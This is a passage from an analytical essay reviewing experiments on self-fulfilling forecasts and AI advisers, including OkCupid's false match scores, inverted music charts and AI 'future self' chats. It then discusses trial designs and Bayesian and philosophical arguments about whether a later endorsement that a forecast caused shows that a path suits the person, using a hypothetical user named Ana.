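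Participants found favourable forecasts much easier to believe. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Lee's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyses the same data and reports an average validity rating of 4.89 for favourable forecasts and 3.70 for unfavourable ones, with no sign that the gap depended on the supposed source. If this carries over to tastes, "you will love boats" may influence Ana more than "boats will bore you", and an adviser rewarded for accuracy would more often gain by encouraging her than by discouraging her. But the gap may be smaller for tastes, because telling someone they would dislike boatbuilding does not insult them the way calling them an impulsive investor does.

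People read these forecasts after the game, so the experiment could not show whether anybody went on to invest as the forecast said. The thesis proposes a follow-up in which people play ten rounds, read an invented forecast of their emotional discipline and then play more rounds. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) had already reported a related experiment with five conditions, in which showing people badly mistaken algorithmic scores of themselves led to self-fulfilling prophecies in their behaviour. This is better evidence than the two-box task provides that an announced forecast can produce the behaviour it describes, but it also concerns behaviour rather than taste.

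### Talking with a simulated older self

An AI can also present a possible future as if it had already happened. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) let people aged 18 to 30 chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. A language model wrote the older self's memories based on the hopes each person had described, so somebody who wanted to teach biology chatted with a retired biology teacher who had fond stories about students. An artificially aged photograph of the person accompanied the messages.

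The study compared 344 people across four conditions. Anxiety fell by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale after the chat and rose by 0.21 among people who only filled in the surveys. People who chatted also felt 0.42 points more connected to their future selves. The increase was about half as large among people who answered the questions about their lives but did not chat. Optimism and self-esteem did not change significantly more after the chat than in the other groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not ask whether anyone's goals had changed, and they built the older self to confirm the goals people already had. They warn that an inaccurate picture of the future could harm present decisions.

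A later experiment by an overlapping team is much closer to Ana's situation. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who each named a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to go to law school or medical school. Some then talked for at least seven minutes with a version of themselves 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice, who had taken one of the two paths. The researchers designed the older self to describe good outcomes. A control group only thought the decision over.

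Among people who met the older self who had taken their first option, 18.4% switched to that option, compared with 8.1% of the control group. For the second option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. Each gap amounts to about four people, and neither was statistically significant. Meeting both older selves had a clearer effect, with 34.2% of that group changing their minds, some in each direction, compared with 10.8% of the control group. The two older selves were content with different choices, so some of the switching probably came from having to think about each life in detail.

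In one group, the AI used what each person had said about their goals to invent a third option they had not considered, and they met an older self who had taken it. A person torn between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. One in five people in this group chose the new option, while 2.7% of the control group chose something other than their original two. Poonsiriwong and colleagues see this as evidence that AI can expand human choice. But the control group never heard of the invented option, so part of the effect may come from hearing the suggestion rather than from meeting the older self. A comparison with a group that only read the suggestion would separate the two.

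Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked for people's choices immediately after the conversation, and those who changed their minds had weaker intentions to follow through. Nobody checked whether they acted on their new choice or were later glad of it. The researchers presented the older selves as a way to imagine the future rather than a prediction of it. An adviser that claimed to know how Ana's life would turn out might influence her more, or she might trust it less.

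### Seeing an AI's account of one's own values

In a few small studies, people saw an AI's predictions of their values. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for a month. An AI then used the conversations to predict how each person would answer a standard 57-item questionnaire about values, and people compared its answers with their own. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which discusses the same study, reports that five preferred the AI's portrait to the one based on their own answers, and that some changed their view of themselves immediately after reading its reasoning.

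Such a change could be an improvement. One woman explained that Korean habits of answering surveys had led her to choose cautious answers in the middle. The AI's portrait may have described her better than she had described herself. But Yun and colleagues found that the AI tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. If many people adopted its portraits, their ideas of themselves would shift in the same direction, and later questionnaires would make the AI look more accurate.

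People can check an AI's description of them more easily when it comes with evidence. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) gave 20 employees of one organisation an AI's ratings of how they communicate at work, with each rating linked to excerpts from their own meetings and messages. Some people revised their self-ratings after reading the excerpts, and others used them to show where the AI had misjudged them. Someone who sees that she interrupted colleagues in four meetings has a reason to revise her self-rating that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. However, the AI had chosen which excerpts to show, and it tended to rate people too highly on socially desirable traits.

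Neither study had a control group, so neither can show how many people would have accepted an inaccurate portrait. Researchers could find out by altering some of the portraits at random, as others have done with predicted ratings for jokes, and asking people about their values again some months later.

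## Field experiments and records of systems in use

The laboratory experiments show that a false prediction can change how people rate something a few minutes later. They are weaker evidence on whether false predictions work as well as true ones when people have more time and better information. Researchers and one company have planted false information in a school, on a dating site and on a music site. The results suggest that the influence of false information depends heavily on how much people find out for themselves.

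### Pupils who were expected to bloom

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson ran the best known of these experiments at an elementary school in California and described it in their 1968 book *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. All the pupils took a disguised IQ test, and their teachers never saw the scores. Rosenthal and Jacobson then gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the pupils, which they had picked at random, and told them to expect these children to bloom intellectually that year.

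When the pupils took the test again at the end of the year, average scores had risen in every grade for both the supposed bloomers and their classmates. In the first and second grades, the bloomers gained significantly more. Rosenthal and Jacobson concluded that the teachers' expectations had helped the younger children, perhaps because teachers paid more attention to pupils they expected to do well. Ana's brother might similarly encourage her more after hearing the adviser's forecast.

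The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike reviewed the book and called the findings worthless because the test was poor. In one ordinary class, the average reasoning score was low enough to suggest that a typical pupil had an intellectual disability. Thorndike quoted a colleague's remark that when a clock strikes thirteen, people should doubt the earlier strokes too. Rosenthal replied that a faulty first test did not invalidate a later increase on the same test.

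Thorndike's criticism is stronger against the general rise in scores than against the bloomers' extra gain. Children who score absurdly low once will usually score higher the next time, whatever their teachers think of them. But the bloomers were chosen at random, so this effect should have raised their scores and their classmates' scores equally, on average. A bad test still makes large chance differences between the groups more likely, especially with only a few bloomers in each class.

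Later research found much smaller effects. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined the results of 18 such experiments and found that the effect almost vanished if teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before researchers planted the expectation. In 2005 Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of work on teachers' expectations. They concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are usually small and temporary, and affect perhaps 5 to 10% of pupils. Teachers' expectations may predict results mainly because teachers judge their pupils accurately.

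Raudenbush's evidence suggests that Ana's brother, who has known her all his life, would be harder to sway than someone she meets in her first week at the workshop. Ana knows a lot about her own patience but nothing about building boats, so when it comes to boatbuilding she is like a teacher who has just met a class. The adviser's forecast might have little effect if she heard it after a few months at the bench. But she hears it before she starts, and may then interpret those months in light of it.

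Rosenthal and Jacobson did not tell the pupils their forecasts. In a 1982 study closer to Ana's situation, Dov Eden and Gad Ravid told some trainees in the Israeli army that they had high potential, and these trainees performed better. This supports the idea that a forecast can make people work harder or more confidently, but the study measured performance, and the trainees could have performed well at something they disliked.

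### False match scores at OkCupid

The dating site OkCupid asks its users questions and calculates a score for how well any two of them match. In the blog post *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, Rudder (2014), one of the site's founders, reports that this score was very good at predicting whether people would reply to each other, have long conversations and exchange contact details. But the users had seen the score, so it might have worked only because the site told people that it did.

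OkCupid told pairs with a true match score of 30% that their score was 90%. These pairs sent more first messages than they otherwise would have, and were more likely to go on to exchange four messages, the site's usual measure of a real conversation. *Does Homogamy Matter* (Lisa Wade, 2014) describes a fuller test that the site ran next. It took pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed each pair one of these three numbers at random, so the displayed score was wrong two thirds of the time. The results for the extreme combinations of true and displayed scores were as follows.

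| True score | Odds of four messages when the site displayed 30% | Odds of four messages when the site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Lowest | In between |
| 90% | In between, and about the same as for a poor match displayed as 90% | Highest |

Badly matched pairs who were told they were well suited talked about as much as well-matched pairs who thought they were badly matched. The false score had an effect even without a real fit, but fit still mattered, because among pairs who saw 90%, the good matches talked more. Rudder published no sample sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the score affected good matches more than bad ones, or how much of the pattern was chance. The "true" score was also only OkCupid's own estimate of compatibility.

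Users could have discovered many of the bad matches by reading each other's profiles and answers, but many probably didn't. In another experiment, OkCupid hid the text of some profiles and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of how users rated each other. Anyone who had found the score reliable before also had good reason to trust it.

Four messages are weak evidence that two people like each other. A reader named Jennifer replied to the post that she had gone on dates with people the site rated above 90% and talked to them for two hours, although they bored her, because she hoped things would improve. Rudder's data also show that behavior on a dating site can be a poor guide to whom people enjoy meeting. OkCupid briefly ran an app that arranged blind dates, and women who used it enjoyed their dates more or less regardless of the man's looks, although on the main site they were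 as choosy about looks as everyone else.

### Songs with an inverted chart

In the mid-2000s the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts helped build a website where visitors could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and others did not. The second group's choices showed which songs people preferred when nobody influenced them.

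In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let two separate groups of visitors download songs for a while, then reversed each group's chart. The most popular song traded places and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least, and so on through all 24 pairs. Later visitors believed the false chart enough to download the worse songs more often than they otherwise would have, and they downloaded fewer songs overall. An adviser that sends people to the wrong pursuits could likewise leave fewer of them with anything they love.

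But the good songs began to regain their popularity. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and found that the swap had favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs. In all 20, the better song gained on its partner, and in most of them it was downloaded more often after the swap. The song that had been the most popular before the swap was at the greatest disadvantage, because visitors had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find it. Even so, the second half of visitors downloaded it more often than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one group and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the recovery was complete.

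In van de Rijt's numerical example of how this can happen, only 15% of people would naturally prefer song A to song B, but by accident 95% of the first visitors choose A. If later visitors compromise between their own taste and the chart, perhaps 55% of them will choose A. The chart then shows 75% for A, so fewer of the next visitors choose it, and A's lead keeps shrinking. The lead can last only if each group chooses A at least as often as the previous group did, which requires a very strong response to the chart. In van de Rijt's own experiment, which ran for longer and used seven pairs of pictures, texts and pieces of music, the option that people preferred without influence won in every trial.

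The chart may have affected mainly which songs people tried. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) analysed earlier experiments on the same site, in which the download counts were genuine. Its model assumes that the counts make people more likely to listen to a song but do not affect whether they download it after hearing it. The model closely reproduced how unequal and unpredictable the songs' success had been. This is good indirect evidence, but a more direct test would compare how often listeners downloaded the same song when its count was high and when it was low.

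If Krumme and colleagues are right, the music site differs from the experiments with jokes and television, where showing people a number changed their ratings of things they had just seen. One possible reason is that visitors to the music site decided whether to keep a song instead of rating it. A visitor who is unsure whether a joke deserves three stars or four may choose the number she is shown, but she doesn't need a number to decide whether to keep a song.

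### How much a false forecast can do without a fit

Van de Rijt also discusses a wine tasting that tested the effect of false ratings on both good and bad wine. In 2009 Robb Willer and colleagues gave people three glasses and showed them the supposed ratings of four earlier tasters, who all rated the first wine highest and the second lowest. The first two wines were identical, and the third was the same wine with vinegar in it. Counting ties as half, 66% of people preferred the first wine to the second, compared with an expected 50% without influence. But only 17% preferred the wine with vinegar to the second wine, although the earlier tasters had supposedly rated it higher, and that share might have been even lower without the false ratings.

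The tasting and the music site both suggest that a false forecast has most influence when people can't easily tell the options apart or haven't tried them yet. The OkCupid result fits this too, since people know very little about each other in their first four messages. The adviser's forecast could easily get Ana into a workshop, and could decide her preference if she would enjoy boats about as much as several other pursuits. It would probably be less likely to make her love boats if she hated sawdust and cold sheds.

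This comparison is limited because new visitors to the music site corrected the mistakes of earlier ones, and nobody had to change their own mind. Ana has already bought the timber and told her friends that she is a boatbuilder, so she may find it harder to admit that the forecast was wrong. Boatbuilding may also suit her better after two years of practice than it did at first, whereas a song stays the same however often people play it.

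### People who ask chatbots what to think

Many people already ask AI systems the kind of question Ana asked. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people consult language models about subjective personal matters. They say someone uses a model as an oracle when she asks it for a judgement, decision or piece of writing, rather than for help in working things out. For example, she uses it as an oracle if she asks "Was my manager unfair to criticise me?", but not if she asks "What might affect whether the criticism was fair?"

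Researchers used a language model to sort three collections of messages. Two were public. One held about 60,000 personal prompts sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and the other held 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people sent to various models, collected in 2026. The third held 140,834 messages from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, some going back to December 2022. When people asked about themselves or others, or wanted a moral judgement, they used the model as an oracle more than 90% of the time in both public collections. When choosing what to do, they used it this way a little under half the time.

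Among the donors, the share of such questions rose steadily until August 2026, with a correlation of 0.80 between the share and time. The correlation measures how steady the rise was, not how large. The increase was clearest for requests to make a decision and to interpret people or situations. Two kinds of oracle question also increased in the older public data, but only the increase in requests for interpretation remained significant when the researchers counted all prompts, including impersonal ones.

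These data don't show how often people ask what they will come to love, because Cheng and colleagues put predictions in the same category as moral judgements and other assessments. "Will I be happy building boats?" would count alongside the question about the manager. The donors were also unusual, since they were paid survey participants who regularly used AI for personal matters, and only 52 of the 932 people who started the survey completed the study.

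The donors misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing any analysis, they ranked the ways they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the most common one. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision fourth when it was the most common use, and asking for different considerations second when it was second to last. Someone like Ana might therefore sincerely tell a friend that she had thought the matter through with her AI and chosen boats herself, even though she had asked it in her messages to choose for her. If she doesn't remember how much she relied on it, she can't take its influence into account.

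After reading a report on their own messages, 51 of the 52 donors accepted it as accurate, and the most common resolution was to rely less on AI for answers. One donor was surprised to learn that two thirds of their requests had been for answers. The donors' agreement is weaker evidence than the earlier mismatch between memory and records, because they had just read an AI's description of them. The study did not test whether they would also accept an altered report.

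How people use AI depends on what they think of it and how it responds to them. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a language model, but some believed they were talking to another person. People who knew it was an AI used 20.0% of their messages to ask for judgements or decisions, compared with 11.1% for those who thought it was a person. In a separate three-week study of 1,015 people, those whose chatbot consistently took their side or consistently challenged them treated it as an oracle slightly more often than those whose chatbot was balanced. People may also rely on AI more as they become familiar with it. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that after five days of using AI models, people said they were more likely to accept and act on the models' suggestions.

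### A month of conversation without a forecast

Conversation with an AI can change what people prefer even if the AI never predicts anything. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both an AI and a human.

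Over the month, the share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what they had talked about.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

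People in the third group also used ChatGPT every day, but their preferences hardly moved, so merely getting used to the software can't explain the change in the other groups. But no group went without AI, and Shi and colleagues relied on what people said they would choose, without checking whom they actually confided in. The groups also differed more at the start than random assignment would usually produce with about 330 people in each. Many people had dropped out or missed too many sessions, which may have made the groups less alike. However, a chance difference would normally shrink later, and this one grew.

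Shi and colleagues found a similar effect after a single conversation. In two experiments with 944 people, they randomly assigned each person to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. The effect appeared even among people who had originally wanted to talk to a human.

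If an adviser had told these people at the start that they would come to enjoy confiding in it, the forecast would have come true for many of them, and the adviser could have taken this as a sign that it understood them. But the daily conversations would have caused much of the change without any forecast. This complicates the silent baseline, because an adviser that says nothing about boats but asks Ana about her woodwork every evening may still be changing how much she likes woodwork.

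### Why later agreement is not an independent test

Suppose a company's adviser tells people they will love a pursuit, and the company's records show that 80% of them now say they do. These records don't independently test the forecasts, because the forecasts may have helped to produce the preferences. OkCupid had the same problem with its match scores until it displayed false ones, and more records of the same kind would not have solved it.

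The records also lack people needed for the comparison. Few people take up boatbuilding without a forecast, so the company has hardly anyone to compare Ana with. People who try boats and hate them may stop using the adviser before their disappointment is recorded. If the company counts only those who stayed, the adviser can look more accurate than it is.

Even what people say about their own experience may come partly from the adviser. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote advice about it reused the model's words and ideas. To rule out the overlap that any two texts on the same dilemma would have, the researchers compared each person's advice with what the same model had told someone else about that dilemma. If the adviser tells Ana that boats will give her "quiet absorption" and she later uses this phrase to describe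 her afternoons, her description may seem to confirm the forecast in detail when she is only remembering its wording.

Companies increasingly use language models to read and classify such conversations. If the adviser that made the forecast also judges whether Ana's messages show that she loves boats, and it can see the forecast, it may read an ambiguous message as confirming it. For example, "Spent all day on the hull again" could come from someone who is enthralled or someone who is fed up.

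### Tests that the forecast cannot contaminate

A better test would keep the forecasts secret. The adviser would write down how likely each person is to love boatbuilding and deposit the forecasts with someone outside the company. Everyone would then get a free place in the same workshop. A year later, the researchers would open the forecasts and check whether people with high forecasts had come to love boatbuilding more often than people with low ones.

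The system that talks to these people during the year must not have access to the forecasts either. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to signs of tension that the people watching him gave unknowingly. An adviser with access to its forecast that someone will develop a great love of boats could unintentionally reveal that forecast by asking more eager questions about the workshop.

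Sealed forecasts can show whether the adviser has any insight, but not how much its announcements influence people. To measure that influence, the researchers could tell a random half of the people their forecasts and withhold them from the rest. Both halves should talk to the adviser equally often, since the month-long study suggests that conversation alone can change preferences. The invented figures below give the share of people who come to love boats under two advisers.

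| Forecast | Adviser with insight | Adviser without insight |
|---|---|---|
| High, and the person hears it | 75% | 75% |
| High, but withheld | 60% | 35% |
| Low, and the person hears it | 15% | 15% |
| Low, but withheld | 20% | 35% |

The two advisers' results differ only among people who did not hear their forecasts. In that group, people given high forecasts by the first adviser are three times as likely to love boats as those given low ones, so its forecasts reflect an existing difference between them. The second adviser's forecasts do not predict who loves boats unless people hear them. Announcing a high forecast raises the share who love boats by 15 percentage points for the first adviser and 40 for the second.

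If 50% of one group and 60% of another would come to love boats, such a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That many workshop places would be expensive, but a company with millions of users could easily run the same trial with cheaper pursuits, such as drawing or birdwatching.

OkCupid lied to its users to learn whether a forecast works equally well when the fit is poor. Researchers could avoid lying by giving everyone a trial day before any forecast and recording how much they enjoyed it. They would then announce or withhold the adviser's honest forecasts at random. If people who disliked the trial day gained as much from hearing an encouraging forecast as people who enjoyed it, the forecast's effect would not depend much on an existing fit. Enjoyment of a single day is only a rough measure of fit, but the forecast could not have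 influenced it.

The person who measures the results should not know what anyone's forecast was or whether they heard it. An interviewer who knows that the adviser predicted someone would love boats may ask leading questions or record a lukewarm answer as enthusiastic. The interviewer could ask about everything people do with their time, without singling out boats, and check what they do when the adviser is not involved. These precautions remove only the interviewer's bias. Hearing the forecast may have changed what a person feels, and a neutral interviewer would then measure the changed feeling accurately. Only people who never heard their forecasts provide a strictly independent test.

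Ana could run a small version of this experiment herself before she asks the adviser for any recommendations. The adviser would choose six weekend courses, three it expects her to love and three it expects her to dislike, and send its forecasts only to a friend. Ana would take the courses in random order, without discussing them with the adviser, and pick her three favourites before her friend showed her the forecasts. If the adviser were only guessing, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching all three. A full match would be fairly good evidence that it can predict what she enjoys at first, but a weekend is too short to show what she would still be glad of after several years.

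## Whether an endorsement the forecast caused is evidence of value

Suppose that five years later Ana is still building boats and is glad she started. Normally her gladness would be good evidence that boats suit her, because people tend to tire of things that don't suit them. But if the adviser's forecast could have made her glad of almost any pursuit, her gladness is weak evidence about boats in particular.

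### How much her endorsement shows

Here, a path "suits" Ana if it is good for her whether or not she endorses it. Boatbuilding might suit her because it uses her patience and brings her good company, or it might not suit her because it would wear out her back. Her endorsement is evidence that boatbuilding suits her only if she would have been less likely to endorse it had it not suited her.

Suppose 200 people like Ana take up boatbuilding, and it suits half of them. Without a forecast, 80 of the 100 suited people and 20 of the 100 unsuited people come to endorse it, so the odds that it suits someone who endorses it are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the adviser tells all 200 that they will love it, 95 of the suited people and 76 of the unsuited people endorse it, and the odds fall to 1.25 to 1, or about 56%.

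This is an application of Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence:

odds after she endorses it = odds before × (chance of endorsing if it suits her) / (chance of endorsing if it doesn't)

The forecast shrinks the fraction from 0.8/0.2, or 4, to 0.95/0.76, or 1.25, because it persuades similar shares of suited and unsuited people. Among those who would otherwise not have endorsed boatbuilding, it persuades 15 of the 20 suited people and 56 of the 80 unsuited ones. A weaker forecast that persuaded only half of these people in each group would leave the fraction at 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the forecast persuaded all of them, endorsement would be no evidence.

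But a forecast may only bring out a fit that already exists. Perhaps the forecast keeps Ana going through the first dull winter until she is skilled enough to enjoy the work. An unsuited person who hears the same forecast also keeps going, but finds the second winter as miserable as the first. In that case, the forecast raises the number of suited people who endorse boatbuilding to 95, while the number of unsuited people who endorse it stays at 20. Endorsement is then slightly stronger evidence than it would be if the adviser had made no forecast.

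| | Suited people who endorse it | Unsuited people who endorse it | Odds that it suits someone who endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 4 to 1 |
| Forecast that works with or without a fit | 95 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Forecast that only brings out a fit | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 4.75 to 1 |

So Ana's endorsement can be good evidence even if the forecast caused it. Its strength as evidence depends on whether the forecast would also have won her over to a path that didn't suit her. The experiments with false match scores and false wine ratings suggest that real forecasts fall between the last two rows.

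Disappointment remains informative in all three cases. If someone fails to endorse boatbuilding without having heard a forecast, the odds are 4 to 1 that it doesn't suit her. The odds are 4.8 to 1 after a forecast that can cause endorsement whether or not boatbuilding suits her, and 16 to 1 after one that can cause endorsement only if it suits her. If Ana dislikes boats even though the adviser told her she would love them, she should take her dislike seriously.

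The adviser's choice of boats may also be evidence. Suppose it would give the encouraging forecast to 60 of the 100 suited people but only 20 of the 100 unsuited ones. Hearing it would raise Ana's odds to 3 to 1 before she started. If the forecast could then lead her to endorse the work whether or not it suited her, her later endorsement would raise them only to 3.75 to 1, assuming that the adviser doesn't favour suggestible people. Nearly all her evidence would come from the adviser's judgement rather than her own five years in the workshop. She would also need better grounds than the adviser's record of accuracy for thinking that it judges people this well.

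Ana's endorsement may become better evidence with time. If the forecast's influence fades, perhaps 90 of the suited people and 30 of the unsuited ones will still endorse boatbuilding after five years, which brings the odds back to 3 to 1. But the influence may not fade. By then Ana may own a bandsaw and half her friends may build boats, which would give her new reasons to keep endorsing boatbuilding even if it never suited her.

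### Endorsement as part of a good life

The calculation assumes that whether boats suit Ana doesn't depend on what she thinks of them. Some philosophers would reply that her attitude is part of what makes her life go well. On a desire-satisfaction view, for example, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Elizabeth Harman (2009) notes in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that, on such a view, the fact that an action will leave someone with satisfied desires makes it true that she should do it, and is not just a sign that she should.

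If loving what one does is itself good, a forecast can create value without detecting any. Similarly, when someone introduces two strangers who become friends, the friendship is worth having even though it didn't exist before they met. On the straight response curve, an honest forecast led 20 more people in every 100 to love boats. On that assumption, those people gained something, and the adviser deserves some credit for it.

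The view is hard to accept if endorsement is all that matters. An adviser could then do Ana just as much good by making her love whatever was cheapest to provide, and a ruined back would count against boats only if she minded it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) acknowledges this worry in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, recalling the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

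More plausibly, endorsement is one part of a good life, along with things like health, money and friends. On this view, Ana is better off loving boats than building them unhappily with the same bad back, but she might have been better off still keeping bees. This weaker view is compatible with the likelihood calculation. Her gladness is good in itself, but it is still weak evidence about everything else that makes boatbuilding good or bad for her.

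### Two paths she would love

Suppose the adviser could make Ana love either boats or beekeeping by telling her that she will. Either forecast would create the value that comes from endorsement, so that value gives the adviser no reason to prefer one to the other.

Sunstein discusses a similar problem in public policy. He and the economist Richard Thaler support nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without taking options away. Their test is whether a nudge makes people better off, as judged by themselves. It is often easy to apply. A man with heart disease wants to take his medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends reminders. A smoker who has failed to quit before finally quits because of the pictures on the packet, and is glad too. Both already wanted the result, and Sunstein thinks such cases are common. When he asked about 200 people online whether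 they had any problem with self-control, 70% said yes.

The test is harder to apply when the nudge produces the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary is enrolled by default in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been a Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, she would have liked that and not wanted to switch either. In another example, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees to it after his doctor emphasises how much he could lose without it, but he would have decided against it if the doctor had emphasised how much he could lose by having it.

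Mary and Thomas will think themselves better off whichever way they go, so their approval can't show which way is better. Sunstein concludes that there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", which means examining directly how well each outcome would serve them. Asking whether people approve can still rule out some options. If a cafeteria puts salad at the front and a customer who takes it doesn't like it, the new layout fails that test. The adviser likewise couldn't defend a forecast that left Ana hating boats, but her being glad about boats can't justify the adviser's choosing them over bees.

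Sunstein compares ordinary nudges to a GPS device, which finds the best route to a place the driver has chosen. Ana had not chosen a pursuit, and dozens could have answered her question. The adviser suggested one through the forecast, which then helped make her want it.

Sunstein also suggests looking at what informed people typically select when they choose actively. In Ana's case, the adviser could find people like her who had tried both boats and bees without hearing a forecast about either. Their preferences would not have been caused by a forecast, so if most of them preferred bees, the adviser would have a reason to suggest bees, even though Ana would have endorsed boats just as warmly.

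The economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their test. In a reply to Sunstein, quoted at length in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (2018), Sugden doubts that later approval is stable enough to rely on. Shortly before surgery, Thomas might look at a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement depends on how somebody has just described the options, so it can't determine how the doctor ought to describe them.

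Ana's endorsement after five years should be more stable than that. She has built boats in good moods and bad ones, so one gloomy article is unlikely to change her mind. But Sugden's objection would apply if she were glad whenever she talked to her adviser and full of doubt whenever she visited her sister, because she would have no settled judgement for the forecast to predict.

Sugden's deeper objection is that the test needs people to have stable preferences underneath their biases, unaffected by context, and he finds no good psychological basis for believing in them. This also threatens the likelihood calculation. If "boats suit Ana" means that she has a hidden preference for boats, there may be no such fact and so no odds to calculate. The calculation is safer if it means something more ordinary, such as that the work uses her abilities and leaves her healthy and solvent. We can learn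 whether planing timber hurts her back without uncovering a hidden preference. But several pursuits may do equally well on such measures, and then there may be no truth about which suited her best.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test gives no single answer for some life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They are concerned with transformative experiences, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, teach a person what something is like when she could not have learned it any other way, and also change her central preferences or goals. Ten years of boatbuilding might qualify, though a weekend course would hardly do so. Ana might come to care most about craftsmanship and solitude if she became a boatbuilder, or about the seasons and her neighbours' gardens if she became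 a beekeeper. She would judge either life by the values it had given her, and she would approve of it.

Asking how happy she would be in each life may not settle the matter. If she would rate her life 9 out of 10 as a boatbuilder and 8 as a beekeeper, the two numbers may reflect different standards. Paul and Sunstein think facts about welfare might still resolve such cases, but they admit the two lives may be hard to compare on any common scale.

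Another possibility is to require approval beforehand as well. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) considers someone who prefers to remain childless but would come to prefer being a parent after adopting. If the government nudged this person into adopting, they would approve afterwards but not beforehand. Requiring approval at both times would rule the nudge out, which seems right. But Pettigrew finds a problem with this requirement and develops an alternative that combines the values a person holds at different times. Asking beforehand would also be little help to Ana, because she had never thought about boats or bees and so had no earlier preference between them.

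### Being glad of a choice that was not the best

Harman examines how people reason from the thought that they will be glad they did something. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. She considers this good reasoning because the same fact, that working would be better, explains both why she would be glad and why she should work. Her future gladness is a sign of the better option, just as endorsement was a fairly good sign of fit among the people who heard no forecast.

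But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. She would love the child and be glad he existed. Harman thinks this gladness would be perfectly reasonable, but that the girl should still wait because her life would go much better if she did. Her gladness would come from loving a particular child, whom she doesn't love yet, and she would feel it even though having him at fourteen was a mistake.

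The girl would be glad either way, since if she waited she would love a later child just as much. Harman thinks this is only part of why the argument fails. People who will be glad whatever they choose tend to infer that every option is reasonable, but here only one is. The underlying mistake is to assume that if someone can foresee that she will reasonably prefer something, and will be in at least as good a position to judge by then, she should prefer it now. Harman rejects this principle because which preferences are reasonable for a person depends on whom she loves and what she is like, and both can change.

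Ana has also become attached to her first dinghy and to the people who helped her build it, and she can reasonably prefer the life that includes them while accepting that beekeeping would have been better for her. Another of Harman's examples, joining the army reserves in peacetime, is closer to her situation. A recruit who had never minded being lazy might become tough and self-assured and be glad of the change. Harman doesn't think that expecting to be glad is a good enough reason to join.

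Harman holds that the prospect of being glad is still a reason to think an action is right, but that other facts can defeat it. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may come from love for someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. She presents this list as incomplete, and a forecast that would have made Ana glad of any pursuit seems to belong on it. Ana's gladness would then not be evidence that she chose the better option, even if everything the adviser told her was true.

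Stronger gladness isn't a reliable sign of a better outcome either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other children considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child but only mildly glad if she doesn't, because prudence arouses less passion than love. Ana might similarly end up more passionate about boats than she would have been about bees, yet be no better off.

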